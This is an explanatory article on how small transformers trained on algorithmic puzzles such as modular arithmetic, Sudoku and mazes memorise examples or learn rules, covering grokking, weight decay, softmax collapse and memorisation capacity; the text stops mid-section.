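# Generalisation and memorisation in small transformers trained on few algorithmic puzzles

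## What is the difference between memorising puzzles and learning their rule?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training changes until the function gives the right outputs on a set of examples. In an algorithmic puzzle, such as addition, Sudoku or finding the shortest path through a maze, an exact rule determines every right output. A network can fit examples of such a puzzle by generalising, which means computing something equivalent to the rule, so that it also answers puzzles outside its training examples correctly. It can also fit them by memorising, which means storing associations specific to the training examples that don't help with any other puzzle.

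A network that has memorised its training puzzles and one that has learned their rule look identical on those puzzles. The difference is easiest to detect in small networks trained on few examples, because researchers can compute the right answer to every unseen puzzle, repeat the training many times under different settings, and sometimes read the learned procedure from the network's weights.

### Training a small transformer

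Most networks in this research are transformers, the design that also underlies large language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a vector. Its layers then alternate two steps. An attention step gives each position a blend of the vectors at other positions, in proportions computed from the vectors themselves. A feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible answer token. The network's adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. Large language models have billions of parameters, while the two-layer transformer in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) had about 400,000.

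Many of the puzzles were arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 the way hours wrap around on a clock. For example, 40 + 70 is 110, and subtracting 97 leaves 13. The network receives the tokens for 40, plus, 70 and equals, and has to produce the token for 13. Each number is a bare symbol, with nothing in the input to show that 41 comes after 40, so the network can learn about the numbers only from the equations in which they appear.

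Training begins with a random split of the full table of equations into a training set and a test set. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, put half of the equations in each. The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are. For a single equation, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token, so the loss is zero if the network is fully confident in the right answer and about 4.6 if it spreads probability evenly over 97 candidates.

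In each optimiser update, the training program runs a batch of training equations through the network (up to 512 at a time in most of Power and colleagues' runs) and averages the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each parameter increased slightly, and adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual limit in *Grokking* was 100,000 updates. The loss never includes the test equations, so no update directly trains the network to get them right.

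### A table with ten blanks

Addition modulo 5 is small enough to write out in full. Its table has 25 entries. Suppose the training set contains the 15 shown here, and the dots mark the ten in the test set:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | · | 2 | · | 4 |
| **1** | · | 2 | 3 | · | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | · | 0 | · |
| **3** | 3 | · | · | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | · | 0 | 1 | · | 3 |

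A lookup table that stores the 15 visible entries gets all of them right, but it has no information about the ten blanks, where random answers would get two right on average. The rule (add, then keep the remainder after division by 5) gets all 25 right. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, contrasts lookup and rule on this same operation and points out that the test set in such tasks is only the missing part of a finite table. The blanks are the same kind of problem as the training examples, so a network that fails on them has fitted the examples without learning the rule that generated them.

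The examples alone give no reason for training to end at the rule. Each blank could hold any of five answers, so 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, different tables agree with the 15 visible entries, and addition is one of them. More examples shrink that number, but even with one blank left, five tables still fit. Many functions fit any finite set of examples, which is called underdetermination.

The network needs assumptions that don't come from the examples to determine the ten missing answers. Suppose its design makes it ignore the order of the two numbers. Then 4 + 2 = 1, which is in the table, also gives 2 + 4 = 1, and five of the ten blanks can be filled this way. Three free choices remain (0 + 1, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2), which leaves 125 candidate tables. If we also assume that no answer appears twice in the same row of the table, only the addition table is left.

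*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes two points at which assumptions like these enter. The first is the model class, the set of functions that the network's design can express. The second is the tie-break, which determines where the training algorithm ends up when many functions in that set fit the data perfectly. In practice, the assumptions mostly favour some functions without ruling out the others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls these soft inductive biases and gives the example of a polynomial of order 150 whose fitting procedure treats terms differently according to their order. The polynomial describes structured data reasonably well but can also fit pure noise exactly.

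Power and colleagues found that transformers learning modular arithmetic tend to need fewer examples for operations in which order does not matter, such as x + y, than for close relatives in which it does, such as x − y. They suggest that this comes from the transformer's design, which lets it easily learn to disregard order by ignoring its information about position. Training also has an influence, because weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every update and so favours solutions with small weights.

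A preference that helps a learner find one rule will mislead it on another. Averaged over all 9,765,625 completions of the small table, every method of filling in the ten blanks gets two right, including addition modulo 5. The no-free-lunch theorems in learning theory are general results of this type. Power and colleagues seem to have found a practical case. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, their network fitted the training equations but did not generalise within its training budget, even with as much as 95% of the table to learn from. It might have generalised with longer training. This operation also has an exact rule that is short to write down, but that was evidently not enough for the network to generalise within the budget.

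A popular explanation is that networks generalise because training favours the simplest function that fits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this relies too heavily on the idea of a "simplest" function. Classical learning theory proves a link between a sufficiently restricted class of functions and good generalisation. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single function, and how simple a function looks depends on the language used to describe it. The objection seems right, but with puzzles whose rules are known, researchers can at least measure whether the rule-following solution is simpler for a given network, for instance whether it needs smaller weights.

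### What a perfect training score is worth

A perfect training score is not evidence that a network has learned a rule. The standard demonstration is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A picture of a ship was then as likely to be labelled "frog" as "ship", so there was no rule to learn. An image network with 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing gives with ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored between 86% and 89% on the test images, depending on the settings.

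Fitting random labels required no change to the learning rate schedule, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a bigger network fitted 95.20% of roughly a million random labels. Zhang and colleagues also switched the usual safeguards against overfitting, including weight decay, on and off. They concluded that these safeguards often help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. Their experiments used photographs, whereas Power and colleagues found weight decay particularly effective on small operation tables.

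Because a network can fit random labels only by memorising them, researchers have since used them to measure how much arbitrary information a network can store (its capacity, in bits) and how long storing it takes. Song and Ye measure both. In some runs, a network still scores poorly on the test when its training score reaches 100% and generalises only long afterwards, a delay called grokking.

### The puzzles and their scoring

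The two main kinds of test are operation tables and grid puzzles. Researchers use the grid puzzles to test recursive networks, which are small networks that repeatedly update their internal state before giving a final answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one on three sets of puzzles in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) followed with a smaller and simpler one, the Tiny Recursive Model, in *Less is More*.

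Sudoku-Extreme contains 9×9 Sudokus so hard that a good solver program has to guess and backtrack 22 times on average. It has 1,000 training puzzles and 422,786 test puzzles. Maze-Hard contains 30×30 mazes whose shortest path is more than 110 steps, with 1,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. An ordinary transformer the same size as Wang and colleagues' network solved no test puzzles in either set. In ARC-AGI, by contrast, every puzzle has its own rule. The solver gets two or three pairs of input and output grids that demonstrate the rule, then has two attempts at producing the output for a new input grid.

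The usual score on Sudokus and mazes is exact-match accuracy, the share of puzzles in which every cell of the answer is correct. For Sudoku, *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (2026) defines it through an indicator that equals 1 only if all 81 cells agree with the solution:

$$\operatorname{Exact}(\hat{y}, y^{\star}) = \mathbb{I}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i^{\star} \ \text{for all } i \in \{1, \dots, 81\}\right]$$

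Here ŷ is the network's grid and y* the solution, and the accuracy is the average of the indicator over the test puzzles. This measure gives no credit for a partly correct grid because a proper Sudoku has only one solution, so a single wrong digit breaks the rule somewhere. Cell accuracy, the share of correct cells, is less strict. When it includes the given digits, a network gets part of its score by copying its input. *What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?* (2026) reports compressed networks that had high cell accuracy but solved no puzzles.

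If a network had a 99% chance of getting each cell right, and errors were independent, it would solve about 44% of Sudokus and one 30×30 maze in 8,500. In practice, errors cluster within particular puzzles. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) reports 95.11% exact match and 96.93% cell accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, so more than half of the scored cells were wrong in an average failed puzzle. On Maze-Hard, it reports 92.0% exact match and 99.67% cell accuracy, so only about 4% of the cells were wrong in an average failed maze.

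Exact match can also be too strict for mazes, though not for Sudoku. A maze may have several shortest paths, but the answer key records only one. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) reports 788 exact matches among 1,000 mazes, plus 191 answers that were valid paths but not the recorded one. The share of mazes solved is between 79% and 98%, depending on how many of those 191 were also shortest paths.

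### Three kinds of test

The easiest test uses new examples of the same kind as the training examples, such as the blanks in the modulo-5 table. But some examples only look new. Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku, for instance, gives essentially the same puzzle. Wang and colleagues therefore split their collection so that no test puzzle is an equivalent version of a training puzzle.

Out-of-distribution tests use examples that differ systematically from the training examples. One version withholds a pattern altogether. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers on a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of 1s occur among the cell and its two neighbours, and 0 otherwise. Gray removed the answers for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns from all direct supervision. If that pattern is 111,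 the right answer is 1, but the answer for each of the three most similar patterns (110, 101 and 011) is 0. Predicting by similarity therefore fails, and Gray proves that nearest-neighbour and several related methods fail in this way.

A transformer can still recover the missing answer, because training covers four consecutive time steps and a wrong value at a hidden position causes errors in later cells that do count towards the loss. This worked in 8 of 80 runs with 50 passes through the training data. With 220 passes, on the patterns that had failed at first, it worked in 47 of 60 runs. A network can therefore infer part of a rule for which it never received the answer, but it does so unreliably, and only when the other examples contain indirect evidence of that part.

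The other out-of-distribution test uses longer or larger examples. Addition modulo 5 has only 25 entries, so it has no larger examples, but Sudoku grids come in larger sizes. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a network trained on 9×9 grids that solved 95.46% of 4×4 puzzles but none of the 16×16 or 25×25 puzzles. On those larger grids it filled in 51.95% and 31.49% of the cells correctly, respectively, well above chance. The networks of Wang and colleagues and of Jolicoeur-Martineau could not process the larger grids without further training, because they have no vectors for symbols above 9.

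## Why do some networks find the rule long after memorising the examples?

Power and colleagues found a long delay between memorisation and generalisation in modular arithmetic, which they named grokking. Their most extreme example is division modulo 97, with half of the table as the training set. The two-layer transformer answered almost every training equation correctly within 1,000 updates, but it barely generalised to the test equations until about 100,000 updates and needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. The test loss rose from about update 100 to about update 100,000. People commonly stop training when test loss rises, but doing so here would have left a network that had only memorised.

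After a network has fitted the examples, its loss is still slightly above zero, so its weights keep changing as training continues. These later changes can replace a memorised solution with one that follows the rule. Researchers disagree about what causes this and why it takes so long.

Power and colleagues compared training settings on a 14,400-entry table for combining reorderings of five objects. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as many examples to generalise as it did with most other settings. But they ran the million-update example without weight decay, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. An explanation of grokking therefore has to cover both the strong effect of weight decay and the runs that generalise without it.

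### What the network computes after grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible additions. It fitted these quickly but took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) to generalise to the rest.

The mechanism represents addition as rotation around a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. At frequency *k*, the number *a* sits *k* × *a* marks around the dial, at an angle of *w<sub>k</sub>a*, where *w<sub>k</sub>* = 2π*k*/113. The network uses five such dials, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and computes the answer in three steps.

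1. The vectors for the two input numbers contain the cosine and sine of their angles on each dial.
2. The attention and feed-forward steps combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. If *A* and *B* stand for the two angles, *w<sub>k</sub>a* and *w<sub>k</sub>b*, this uses two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B$$

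3. The output weights give every candidate answer *c* a score, or logit, that is a weighted sum of cos(*w<sub>k</sub>*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the five dials.

A cosine is never larger than 1, and here it equals 1 only if *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest score.

For example, 50 + 80 is 130, and subtracting 113 leaves 17. On the dial with *k* = 14, 50 is at mark 22 (14 × 50 = 700, less six full turns of 113) and 80 is at mark 103. Their cosines are 0.341 and 0.849, and their sines are 0.940 and −0.528. The first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528, or about 0.786, which is the cosine for 17 on that dial. The table gives the scores of three candidate answers if all five dials have equal weight (the totals use unrounded values).

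| Frequency *k* | *c* = 17 | *c* = 18 | *c* = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| **Total** | **5** | **−1.97** | **2.59** |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, which tie. A single dial would also put 17 first, but by a tiny margin. With *k* = 14 alone, the answer 25 would score 0.998. Using several dials makes the margin large because a wrong answer that is close on one dial is usually far away on another.

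Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the computation. When they deleted everything from the network's output except the components at the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they blocked the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the feed-forward step affects the output, the loss rose to 5.27. This is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability, which would yield a loss of 4.73.

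Networks trained on the same task can use different numbers of frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same periodic computation in circuits that range from concentrated to almost fully spread out, depending on the training algorithm. (A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation.) *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also finds the periodic structure in diffusion models, which are better known for generating images, so it isn't specific to transformers.

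### The rule forms before test accuracy rises

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the training run and measure how much the network relied on them at each point. One measure, the restricted loss, keeps only those frequencies in the output. Another, the excluded loss, removes them and measures how well the remainder still answers the training equations. They divided the run into three phases:

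- **Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400).** The training loss falls, and so does the excluded loss. The network is fitting the examples without the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** The training and test losses hardly move, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall. The answers to the training equations depend more and more on the trigonometric circuit. The sum of the squared weights falls.
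- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The sum of squared weights drops sharply as weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly drops.

The jump in test accuracy therefore comes well after the network has begun to learn the rule. Until cleanup, the memorising part still adds wrong scores on unseen equations, and these can outweigh the right ones. However, researchers cannot use the two measures to predict when a network will generalise, because computing them requires knowing the final circuit.

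### Why weight decay can favour the rule

The three phases describe the replacement but don't explain why it happens. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed that it happens because the rule requires a smaller weight norm than memorisation does. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

With weight decay, training in effect minimises the sum of two terms:

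$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Training with weight decay minimises the sum of the ordinary loss on the training equations and a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. A network that already gets every training equation right can still lower the ordinary loss by making its scores larger, and so its answers more confident, but that usually takes larger weights, which raises the penalty. Suppose a memorising circuit and a rule circuit produce equally large scores on the training set, but the rule circuit needs a smaller weight norm. The ordinary loss is the same for both, so the rule circuit has the lower total. Training can therefore reduce the total by strengthening the rule circuit and weakening the memorising one.

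Which of the two is smaller depends on the number of training examples, *D*. If we add an equation to the training set, a circuit that follows the rule already answers it correctly and doesn't need to change, so *P*<sub>gen</sub> stays constant. A memorising circuit has to store nearly every new equation, so *P*<sub>mem</sub> rises with *D*. With fewer than five examples, say, storing them should be cheaper than building a mechanism for modular addition. The rising cost of memorisation therefore starts below the flat cost of the rule and crosses it at the critical dataset size:

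$$P_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_{\text{gen}}$$

The strength of weight decay should change how quickly the network generalises, but not the number of examples at which the rule needs smaller weights than memorisation does. A small operation table may also have too few entries to reach that number. This might be why Power and colleagues' network never generalised on x³ + xy² + y, although nobody seems to have measured the size of the weights each solution needs for that operation.

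Varma and colleagues measured the weight norm that networks need to reach a given score on addition modulo 113, both by memorising and by following the rule. For memorisation they trained networks on random labels, which have no rule to learn. For the rule they used networks trained on large parts of the addition table, after checking that more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric circuit. The norm needed rose with the number of examples in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the others. It also varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some that followed the rule.

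A general rule that needs smaller weights than memorisation does not by itself produce a delay. Varma and colleagues ran a simulation with two hand-built lookup tables, one right everywhere and the other right only on the training set. They saw grokking only if the generalising table was slower to learn and also needed smaller weights to produce the same outputs. If both tables were equally fast to learn, the training and test losses fell together. If the generalising table needed larger weights, the test loss never fell.

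### A network that went back to memorising

If the efficiency argument is right, grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table of additions modulo 113 until they answered everything correctly, then continued training them on only a small part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the removed equations fell to nearly zero while accuracy on the remaining ones stayed at 100%, an effect they call ungrokking.

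The networks had already been trained on all the equations they now got wrong, and the training set contained nothing new, so ordinary forgetting, in which new material displaces old, does not easily explain the result. The result also counts against the idea that longer training simply brings a network closer to the rule. As predicted, a sharp transition occurred at a particular subset size, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Varma and colleagues also saw ungrokking on many other operations, and for most of them the transition was again independent of weight decay.

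Varma and colleagues also predicted that near the critical size a network might keep both the memorising and generalising circuits and generalise only partly. They trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 equations, and at least six did so. One reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 equations. Networks that had first learned the full table reached the same accuracy when their training set was then cut to only 800 to 1,000 equations. The critical size therefore depends on where training starts as well as on the task, and they call it an oversimplified concept.

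I think the reversal is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations, because it is surprising and Varma and colleagues predicted it before they observed it. But their account does not explain why the rule is slower to learn. It also relies on weight decay, so it does not directly explain Power and colleagues' million-update run. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may itself have a similar, weaker tendency towards solutions with smaller weights.

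### Slow and fast changes to the network's features

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) give an example that is harder to explain with accounts based on weight size. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 90% of the additions modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network grokked, and its weight norm increased during training.

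Their explanation is about features, the quantities that a network computes internally from its input. In "lazy" training, the weights move so little that the features stay close to their random starting state. The output *f* then changes almost linearly with the weights *w*:

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

Here *w*<sub>0</sub> are the starting weights and *x* is the input. A network can fit its training set this way by combining random features, but it will do badly on new examples if those features don't suit the task. In "rich" training, the features change. In this account, grokking happens when a network first fits the examples lazily and only later learns useful features.

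Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant lets tiny weight changes produce large changes in the output, which makes training lazier. Increasing the constant lengthened the delay, and reducing it removed the delay. This also worked on Nanda and colleagues' transformer, where reducing the constant to 0.15 nearly removed the delay.

Large starting weights also make training lazy. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had already used the weight norm to explain grokking and induced it on images, language and molecules. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) object that the norm alone can't determine whether a network generalises. In many networks, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant *c* multiplies the output by *c<sup>L</sup>*, where *L*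 is a fixed number such as the number of layers. This doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so whatever answers such a network gives at one norm, it can also give at any other.

Lyu and colleagues instead used this scaling to work out when the network leaves the lazy phase. Suppose the starting weights are α times some fixed set of weights, with α large. Weight decay shrinks them to about αe<sup>−λt</sup> times that set after training time *t*, while their direction hardly changes. As long as this factor is large, a slight change of direction is enough to fit all the examples. The lazy phase ends when the factor has fallen to about 1, which gives

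$$t \approx \frac{\log \alpha}{\lambda}$$

Larger starting weights or weaker weight decay should therefore lengthen the delay, and both did in their experiments on addition modulo 97. They proved that the transition is sharp for large α, which helps explain why test accuracy rises suddenly rather than gradually.

One of their examples resembles the table with blanks. They gave a simple model 5% of the entries in an ordinary 97×97 multiplication table, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. According to the theory, such a model in the lazy phase fits the visible entries and fills almost all the blanks with zeros. The model fitted the visible entries in about ten steps, but its test loss only fell sharply after about a million. The late phase leads to solutions with small weights, and the simplest completion of a multiplication table happens to be such a solution.

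On other data, the late phase can lower test accuracy, which Lyu and colleagues call misgrokking. They constructed a two-class problem with 32 training examples that suited the lazy solution. The model's test accuracy first reached 100%, then fell to nearly 50%, about chance.

This account explains the runs without weight decay better than the weight-penalty argument does, but it is less specific about how much data is needed. Kumar and colleagues say that the training set must be large enough for eventual generalisation and small enough that training and test performance don't improve together, but they don't derive either limit. The account also doesn't explain why deeper networks often fail to generalise without weight decay.

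### When the softmax runs out of precision

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that some of these networks stop learning because of rounding errors. The softmax is the function that turns a network's scores *z* into probabilities. It gives answer *y* the probability

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Computers usually store these numbers in a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, so adding a very small number to a large one can leave the large one unchanged. With 113 possible answers, this happens if the right score is at least 22 higher than every other. The sum in the denominator then equals *e* raised to the right score, so the computed probability of the right answer is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. The part of the gradient that would strengthen the right answer also becomes zero. Prieto and colleagues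 call this softmax collapse.

Scores grow this large because, once every training answer is right, scaling them all up still lowers the loss. Doubling every score, for example, makes the network more confident without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that after this point the updates largely scale up the scores, mostly by enlarging the existing weights. This delays other learning and can eventually stop it. Weight decay counteracts the growth of the weights, which would explain why it so reliably produces grokking.

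They tested the idea with several changes, all without weight decay:

- **More precise arithmetic.** With 64-bit numbers in the softmax, collapse came later and test accuracy rose further. With 16-bit numbers it came earlier. On the smallest training sets, even 64 bits did not help.
- **A gentler softmax.** They replaced *e<sup>z</sup>* with *z* + 1 for scores of zero or above and 1/(1 − *z*) for negative scores, so that the terms grow far more slowly. A network trained on 40% of the additions modulo 113, which had been stuck at chance, now grokked. Its weight norm increased substantially along the way.
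- **Updates that don't enlarge the weights.** They removed from each gradient the component that points along the current weights. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then reached 100% on the test within 400 updates, with no initial period of memorising.

These are direct interventions, so the evidence that rounding errors can prevent grokking is strong. The evidence that they explain the delay in general is weaker. Kumar and colleagues' network generalised late even though it trained on squared error, the squared difference between output and target. This loss involves no softmax, and a network can't keep lowering it by enlarging correct scores. Prieto and colleagues also say that their account does not fully explain why generalisation is so sudden.

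In another of their experiments, they replaced the separate symbol for each number with a random code of 14 binary digits. The examples were then harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy rose together. The delay is therefore a property of the whole set-up and not of modular addition itself.

### How long the delay lasts

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) relates the length of the delay to the logarithm of the ratio between the weight norm after memorisation and the final norm. Multiplication modulo 97 took about 3.5 times as long as addition, and its memorised solutions had larger norms. This difference is odd because, as Power and colleagues had pointed out, multiplication modulo a prime, leaving out zero, is the same task as addition modulo one less than that prime, with the symbols renamed. The law links the longer delay to the larger norm but doesn't explain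 why memorising multiplication needed a larger one.

The most complete proof, in *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026), is for a much simpler model: ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features using squared error and weight decay. If the model has 1,000 weights and 100 examples, the weights can change in 900 independent directions without affecting any training answer. The examples provide no gradient in these directions, so the random starting values there spoil the answers to new examples until weight decay shrinks them. Each update multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. With η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, halving them takes about 6,900 updates.

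For features drawn from a bell curve, Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the test error cannot fall to ε before update

$$t_2 \ge \frac{1}{2.02\,\eta\lambda}\,\ln\left[\frac{\nu^2}{8\epsilon}\left(1-\frac{n}{m}\right)\right]$$

where *m* is the number of weights, *n* the number of examples and ν² the variance of the starting weights. With the values above, ν² = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 12,000 updates. A matching formula says that the model fits its training set within about 1,500. Making weight decay ten times weaker raises the first figure to about 120,000 and leaves the second unchanged. Their experiments followed these formulas closely, and a small two-layer neural network responded to the settings in a similar way.

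Xu and colleagues argue that earlier proofs left gaps. For example, Lyu and colleagues showed that late training approaches a point that meets certain necessary conditions for the best small-weight solution, but such a point may not generalise. The ridge regression proof covers the whole sequence, from early fitting through a long period of poor test results to eventual generalisation. Because the model's features never change, the proof also shows that grokking doesn't always require feature learning. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, had already observed delayed generalisation in linear regression and other models that aren't neural networks.

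But in this model the delay becomes infinite without weight decay, so it can't explain why some networks generalise without it. The delay also depends on data differently than it does in modular arithmetic. With fewer examples, the regression model fits its training set sooner but generalises at about the same time, whereas Power and colleagues' transformers took far longer to generalise. Varma and colleagues list this steep increase among the things their own account doesn't explain.

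## How much can a small network memorise, and how quickly?

A network can memorise its training set before it learns the rule only if it has the capacity to store the answers and stores them faster than it learns the rule. The explanations based on weight norm and feature learning don't give the network size at which memorisation comes first. Researchers use random labels to measure both the capacity and the speed of memorisation.

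### Capacity in bits

Suppose each example has one of *V* equally likely labels. A network that knows nothing about an example can do no better than give every label a probability of 1/*V*, and specifying the right label then takes log<sub>2</sub> *V* bits. Training raises the probability of the right label, so specifying it takes fewer bits. The reduction is the amount that the network has memorised. Over *n* examples it adds up to

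$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\log_2 V + \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

where *p*(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability that the network gives to the right label of example *i*. With 115 labels, log<sub>2</sub> *V* is about 6.85. A network that is certain of the right label has memorised 6.85 bits about that example, and one that gives it a probability of one half has memorised 5.85.

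To find a network's capacity, researchers train copies of it on larger and larger random datasets. At first *M* grows in step with the dataset, because the network memorises all of it. *M* then levels off at the network's capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to transformers built like GPT-2, an early large language model. The data were random sequences of 64 tokens from a list of 2,048, so each sequence contained 704 bits. For a network with 469,000 parameters, *M* levelled off at about 1.69 million bits, the content of 2,400 sequences. Capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

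This figure is a lower bound, because gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the weights that store the most. It also depends on training time. In one comparison, a network memorised little more than half as many bits from the largest dataset as from smaller ones, and Morris and colleagues expect that longer training would have raised the total. Individual networks stored between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per parameter, depending on depth and width. Using 32 bits of computer memory for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision was not used to store data.

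Other set-ups give lower figures. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), two-layer transformers learned a random number between 1 and 512 for each pair of numbers and stored 2.9 bits per parameter. Training only the token vectors and leaving the rest of the network random reduced this to 0.4 bits per trained parameter. Song and Ye estimate about 0.785 bits per parameter for their two-layer transformers, and an earlier version of their paper gave 2.16.

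The constant therefore depends on the training and the measurement method as well as the network. Song and Ye's strong weight decay probably lowers their figure, since networks need larger weights to store more random labels.

### Half a division table

Song and Ye used capacity to study division modulo a prime *p*, where *a*/*b* is the number that gives *a* when multiplied by *b*. They define the complexity of a training set as the number of bits needed to store its labels without using the rule:

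$$K = n \log_2 V$$

For *p* = 113, there are 113 choices for *a* and 112 for *b*, which can't be zero. That makes 12,656 equations, and half of them, 6,328, form the training set. The token list has 115 entries: the 113 numbers, a division sign and an equals sign. *K* is therefore 6,328 × log₂ 115, or about 43,000 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to store the training set. With the earlier constant of 2.16, the threshold would be about 20,000.

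A network with enough room still needs time to fill it. Song and Ye measure two times, both in epochs:

- The memorisation time, *T*<sub>mem</sub>, is how long the network takes to get 99% of the labels right in a random dataset with the same *K*.
- The generalisation time, *T*<sub>gen</sub>, is how long it takes to reach 99% on the test equations when it trains on real division.

### How long memorising takes

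The memorisation time depends mainly on the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. If *P* is the number of parameters and *C* the number of bits per parameter, this share is *f* = *K*/(*CP*). Song and Ye fitted the formula

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.11 f}$$

so each additional tenth of capacity roughly triples the time. The table compares the formula with separate runs that they made on 6,328 random labels. Each measured value comes from two runs, and the table gives the average for the two largest networks.

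| Parameters | Share of capacity, *f* | Epochs from the formula | Epochs measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,544,000 | 0.04 | 18 | 17 |
| 146,000 | 0.38 | 800 | 814 |
| 114,000 | 0.49 | 2,700 | 10,416 and 11,724 |
| 99,000 | 0.56 | 6,000 | more than 30,000 |
| 92,000 | 0.60 | 9,600 | more than 30,000 |

The formula works well for the two largest networks, but its estimates are far too low when the data would fill about half or more of a network's capacity. One reason may be that the main experiments ended after 5,000 epochs and the fits exclude runs that hadn't finished by then. The two smallest networks in the table had more than enough capacity for all the labels, yet neither memorised them within 30,000 epochs.

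Song and Ye suggest that the time grows exponentially because examples interfere with each other. An update that improves the answer to one example can spoil others that the network has already stored. Suppose that keeping each stored example intact blocks *c* of the *P* directions in which the weights can change, and that these directions are random. The average share of an attempted update (measured by its squared length) that survives *n* stored examples is then

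$$\left(1 - \frac{c}{P}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-nc/P}$$

If learning slows down in proportion, the time grows as *e<sup>nc/P</sup>*. For a fixed number of labels, *n*/*P* is proportional to *f*, so the time grows exponentially with *f*, as in the fitted formula. With *c* = *V* − 1, the predicted exponent is between 11.6 and 15.4 for the primes in the main experiment, close to the measured 11.1. But Song and Ye chose this value of *c* after seeing the data, and they haven't measured how many directions a stored example blocks. The exponent also depends on training. In a separate analysis, it fell from 17.6 to 7.2 when every update used the entire training set instead of a batch of 512.

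### Three regimes

The generalisation time also falls as networks grow, but more steadily. Song and Ye fitted

$$T_{\text{gen}} \propto p^{-0.45}\, P^{-1.109}$$

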